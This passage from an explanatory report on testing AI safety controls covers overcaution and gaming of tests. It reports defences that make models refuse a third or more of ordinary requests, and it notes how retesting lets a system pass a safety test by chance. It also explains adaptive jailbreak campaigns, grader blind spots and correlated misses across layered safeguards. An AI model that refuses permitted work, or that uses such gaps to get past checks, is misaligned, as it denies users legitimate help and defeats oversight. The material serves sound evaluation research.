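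The developer should fix the number of cases in advance and report every attempt. A system with a true failure rate of 0.1% passes a test of 2,995 fresh cases one time in twenty. A developer who makes changes that don't lower that rate and retests 14 times has about an even chance of passing at least once.

### Choosing the inputs

A confidence limit applies only to inputs like those in the test. A developer needs to test ordinary requests, harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones, and requests that are likely to cause violations, and report the results for each group separately. If 2,920 easy cases and 80 hard ones all produce no violations, pooling them gives a limit of 0.1%, but the limit for the hard cases alone is 3.7%. For the dose field, hard cases include notes that give no dose, mention two doses, or state a child's weight in pounds.

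Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real questions from chatbot users. The benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. The benchmarks may be good tests of misuse, since real attacks can also look unlike ordinary questions, but they can't replace a sample of ordinary use.

### Variants are not independent cases

Testing reworded versions of a harmful request adds much less evidence than testing new requests, because a control that recognises a request in one wording will often recognise it in another. If a developer rewrites each of 80 requests in ten ways and the control never fails, the upper limit on its failure rate is therefore higher than the 0.37% (at 95% confidence) that 800 independent prompts would support.

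Statisticians describe the similarity of outcomes within a family of variants by a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the outcomes are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. With m variants per request, the effective number of cases is approximately

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

At ρ = 0.5, the 800 prompts count as about 145 independent cases, and adding more variants of the same 80 requests could never raise that number above 160. At ρ = 1, the 800 prompts count as 80 independent cases.

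*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which tests safety training in many languages, handles the problem by resampling whole families of prompts when it computes confidence intervals. This doesn't work when there are no violations, because every resample is clean too. Nor can ρ be estimated from a clean test, since all the outcomes are the same. The cautious choice is to count each request once, so that the 80 families support an upper limit of 3.7% on the share of similar requests for which at least one of the ten variants gets through. The same caution applies to the 0% success rate of static attacks that Tran and colleagues report for Gemma, because it comes from disguised versions of 80 requests.

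Repeating a prompt shows how much its outcome varies. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful requests through four models at 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received different verdicts (refusal, partial answer or compliance) in different runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the overall verdict 92.5% of the time.

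Larsen recommends one to ten runs per prompt, depending on the temperature. That is enough to find a model's usual verdict but not to rule out occasional violations. If a prompt causes a violation 5% of the time, there is a 60% chance that ten runs will show none, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

### Measuring the grader

When software can't check a bound exactly, the grader is usually another language model. Let m be its miss rate, f its false alarm rate and θ the true violation rate. The grader then flags a share θ(1 − m) + (1 − θ)f of the outputs. Solving for θ gives

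θ = (flagged share − f) / (1 − m − f).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this correction, which researchers first developed for imperfect medical tests. They estimate the two error rates from outputs that people have also labelled, and their confidence interval accounts for the uncertainty in those estimates. In one of their examples, about 200 labelled outputs narrow the interval to 10 percentage points, which is far too wide to support a claim about rates near 0.1%.

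*SARSteer* (2025), a study of steering in models that process audio, compared its grader's labels with human labels on 500 outputs. The grader wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 outputs that people labeled safe, a false alarm rate of 13.7%. It missed 3 of the 186 that people labeled unsafe, a miss rate of 1.6%. The paper reports the miss rate as 3 in 500, which is too low because the denominator should include only unsafe outputs. If this grader flagged 20% of outputs in a new test, the violation rate corrected for both kinds of error would be 7.4%.

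When violations are rare, most flags are false alarms, so people should read every flagged output. The grader will still miss some fraction m of violations, which raises the confidence limit by a factor of 1/(1 − m). If it misses half, 2,995 cases without a confirmed violation support the claim that the violation rate is below 0.2%, instead of below 0.1%. The developer can estimate m by running the grader on outputs that people have already identified as violations.

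A grader's error rate on one kind of output may not apply to another. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing only the style of the text could raise a grader's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that graders are worse at judging advice in regulated fields such as finance than at recognising explicit harm such as violence.

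*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 outputs that one automated grader had called harmful. People agreed that the output was harmful in only 1,437 cases. Other graders did little better than chance on average. The test was unusually hard because the first grader had already flagged every output. It also provides no evidence about harmful outputs which that grader missed. Still, a control can change the style of a model's output, so a developer should measure the grader's errors separately with the control on and off.

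### Comparing results with and without the control

A test of a control should compare two runs that differ only in whether the control is on. The developer should count both the violations the control prevents and the new ones it causes. A fall from 30 violations to 20 could mean that the control prevented 10, or that it prevented 20 and caused 10 new ones.

Small benchmarks often can't detect a real improvement. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,700 prompts per condition if the two conditions use separate sets of prompts. HarmBench's 400 prompts give a 19% chance. Using the same prompts in both conditions can reduce the number needed, because differences in difficulty between prompts then affect both results.

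Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, compared 11 defences on six small open models, measuring both safety and its drawbacks. The table shows results for five of the defences on Qwen2-7B. The perplexity filter rejects prompts made of improbable text. Llama Guard uses a separate classifier to check the output. Intention Analysis has the model identify the user's purpose before it answers, SmoothLLM runs several altered copies of the prompt, and Self-Defend has the model check the request for harm. The refusal columns count only full refusals.

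| Defence | Unsafe requests answered | Ordinary requests refused | Harmless but sensitive-sounding requests refused | School mathematics | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 1.6% | 8.0% | 80% | 1.0× |
| Perplexity filter | 14.0% | 43.3% | 18.4% | 80% | 1.1× |
| Llama Guard | 14.0% | 3.2% | 8.4% | 80% | 1.0× |
| Intention Analysis | 9.0% | 9.8% | 14.0% | 30% | 0.9× |
| SmoothLLM | 11.0% | 3.5% | 14.9% | 72% | 5.8× |
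| Self-Defend | 0.5% | 36.6% | 52.4% | 50% | 1.0× |

Self-Defend would score very well in a test that measured only unsafe answers, but it refused more than a third of ordinary requests. The perplexity filter refused 43% to 45% of ordinary requests on every model, and on Qwen it reduced the number of unsafe answers by only two or three. Zhang and colleagues recommend rule-based filters such as this one as often the safest default for general-purpose assistants, because they preserve accuracy and speed, but their results don't support this advice.

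Testing accuracy on only one subject can also miss a problem in another. With Llama Guard, Qwen's mathematics score was unchanged, but its score on health questions fell from 49% to 15%. An output checker can't make the model reason worse, so Llama Guard may have blocked correct answers or interfered with the marking.

The same defence can make one model safer and another less safe. PriorityGoal, which tells the model to put safety before helpfulness, reduced the share of unsafe answers from 18% to 7.5% on DeepSeek-V2-Lite but raised it from 7.5% to 26% on Llama-3.1-8B. Developers should therefore test a defence on the model they plan to use.

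The study covers jailbreak defences, but its safety test used plainly worded unsafe questions, so the results don't show how well the defences resist attacks. GPT-4o-mini graded the responses, and the researchers checked 200 of its labels by hand but did not report how many were wrong.

### When two controls miss the same cases

Developers often combine several controls so that one can catch what another misses, which is called defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that very high safety usually requires this because no single technique is reliable enough. Combining controls helps less when they often fail on the same inputs.

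Suppose control A misses 1% of unsafe outputs and control B misses 5%. If their failures are independent, together they miss 0.05% (0.01 × 0.05). If B misses everything that A misses, together they miss 1%, and B adds no protection.

Two controls can miss the same cases because some cases are hard for both. Suppose one case in ten is hard, A misses 10% of the hard cases, B misses 50% of them, and neither misses an easy one. The average miss rates are still 1% and 5%. Even if the controls fail independently within the hard cases, both miss 0.5% of all cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5), ten times the 0.05% obtained by multiplying the average rates.

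To measure the overlap, the developer should run both controls on every unsafe case, including cases that the other control has already blocked. In 10,000 cases, A would miss about 100 and B about 500. Independence predicts about 5 joint misses. If the test finds 50, B misses half of what gets past A. Researchers often express the overlap as a correlation φ, which is 0 for independent failures:

joint miss rate = m_A·m_B + φ·√(m_A(1 − m_A)·m_B(1 − m_B)).

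With the miss rates above, φ = 0.3 gives a joint miss rate of 0.70%.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured such overlaps by attacking each layer separately and then scoring every layer on all the resulting prompts. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes what seems to be the same experiment, with seven layers protecting one model. All fifteen measurable pairs of layers were positively correlated, with correlations from 0.30 to 0.75. Almost all of the association disappeared when cases were grouped by difficulty. Difficulty explains the overlap, but the overlap remains in deployment because the system still receives the hard cases.

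Decades ago, Knight and Leveson showed that separately written versions of a program don't fail independently. Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent failures either, since researchers have found correlated errors across vendors. Extra controls also add false alarms, so two controls that each reject 2% of harmless requests may together reject up to 4%.

### Testing against people who adapt

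A static test uses fixed inputs, but after release, people trying to get past the control can see which requests fail and change them. Even a perfect result on a static test therefore puts no upper limit on how often they succeed, as the adaptive attack on BarrierSteer showed.

In an adaptive test, the testers work against the complete system and learn from its responses. Kaur points out that the unit of analysis is then the whole campaign, so an expert who tries a hundred prompts, each informed by the last, has run one trial. If ten independent campaigns all fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance that another similar campaign succeeds is still 26%. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 campaigns with no successes. Few developers can run that many, so they should report the testers' skill, time and access, and limit their claims to that level of effort.

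A failed campaign is informative only if the same testers would probably have beaten a weak control. Kaur recommends checking this with a positive control, a version of the system known to be vulnerable. If testers succeed 90% of the time against inadequate controls and 10% of the time against adequate ones, one failed campaign cuts the odds that the control is inadequate by a factor of nine. If they succeed 85% of the time even against adequate controls, the factor is only 1.5. These success rates are illustrative, and the rate against adequate controls is especially hard to measure.

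After fixing a weakness, the developer should start new testing campaigns, because rerunning the prompts that exposed the weakness is a static test and shows only that those prompts no longer work.

### Which outputs a controller can reach

A correction loop can't succeed if no feedback leads the model to an acceptable output. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) studies this limit with control theory. For a given starting prompt, the reachable set after t turns contains every measured output that some sequence of t inputs can produce. A set of outputs is controllable if the model can reach all of them from every starting prompt. In their experiments, Cheng and colleagues relaxed this requirement to 90% of starting prompts.

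They estimate the reachable set by sampling inputs and sorting the outputs into N categories. To observe every category with a probability of at least p, with confidence 1 − δ, the number of samples must be at least

m = max(N, ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p)).

With two categories (safe and unsafe), p = 0.1% and δ = 5%, this comes to 3,688 samples. The calculation is much like the one for clean cases and has the same limitation. If no unsafe output appears, the result supports only the claim that the probability of unsafe output is below 0.1% for the chosen distribution of inputs, while an attacker needs just one input that works.

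Cheng and colleagues asked three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters to write stories at a given level of formality, on a scale from 0 to 1. After each attempt, they told the model the requested level and the level it had produced. Without examples in the prompt, none of the models could reach the full range within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B still could not. The models often overshot the target despite the precise feedback.

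A model that ignored the request and wrote at random levels of formality would eventually cover the full range, so Cheng and colleagues also measured the gap between the formality requested and the formality produced. Without examples, this gap averaged about 0.25 even for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 0.33 for random levels. They stress that their guarantees don't carry over to different inputs, starting prompts or ways of measuring the output.

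### Matching the test to the guarantee

A test should target the condition that a control's guarantee depends on.

| Control | What is guaranteed | Condition | Test that would expose a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token mask | Finished outputs satisfy the formal rule | The engine enforces the whole rule, and generation reaches the end token | Check outputs with a separate validator, including cases near the length limit |
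| Reweighting by estimated safety | No unsafe text, in theory | The estimates are exact at every token | Have people label outputs that the estimator rates as safe |
| Divergence budget | A limit on how far the output distribution moves from a safer model's | The safer model rarely violates the bound, and the total budget is small | Calculate the limit for a specific rare violation, then count violations in long responses |
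| Steering with a learned barrier | Each correction satisfies the barrier condition | The learned region matches real harm, and hidden states change smoothly | Run new adaptive campaigns and have people grade the text |
| Checker that stops or rewinds | Released text has passed the checker; a certificate can also limit average risk as the checker scores it | The checker is accurate on current requests | Have people label released text, especially after repeated alarms |
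| Self-correction | None for a single output; a predictable long-run share of good outputs | Repair and break rates stay constant | Revise outputs already known to be good and count the breaks |
| Correction with outside feedback | The accepted version passes the check | The check covers the whole bound | Apply a held-out check that the loop never uses |
| Two layers | A joint miss rate no higher than that of the better layer | Both layers check every output, and either can block it | Run both on the same unsafe cases and count joint misses |
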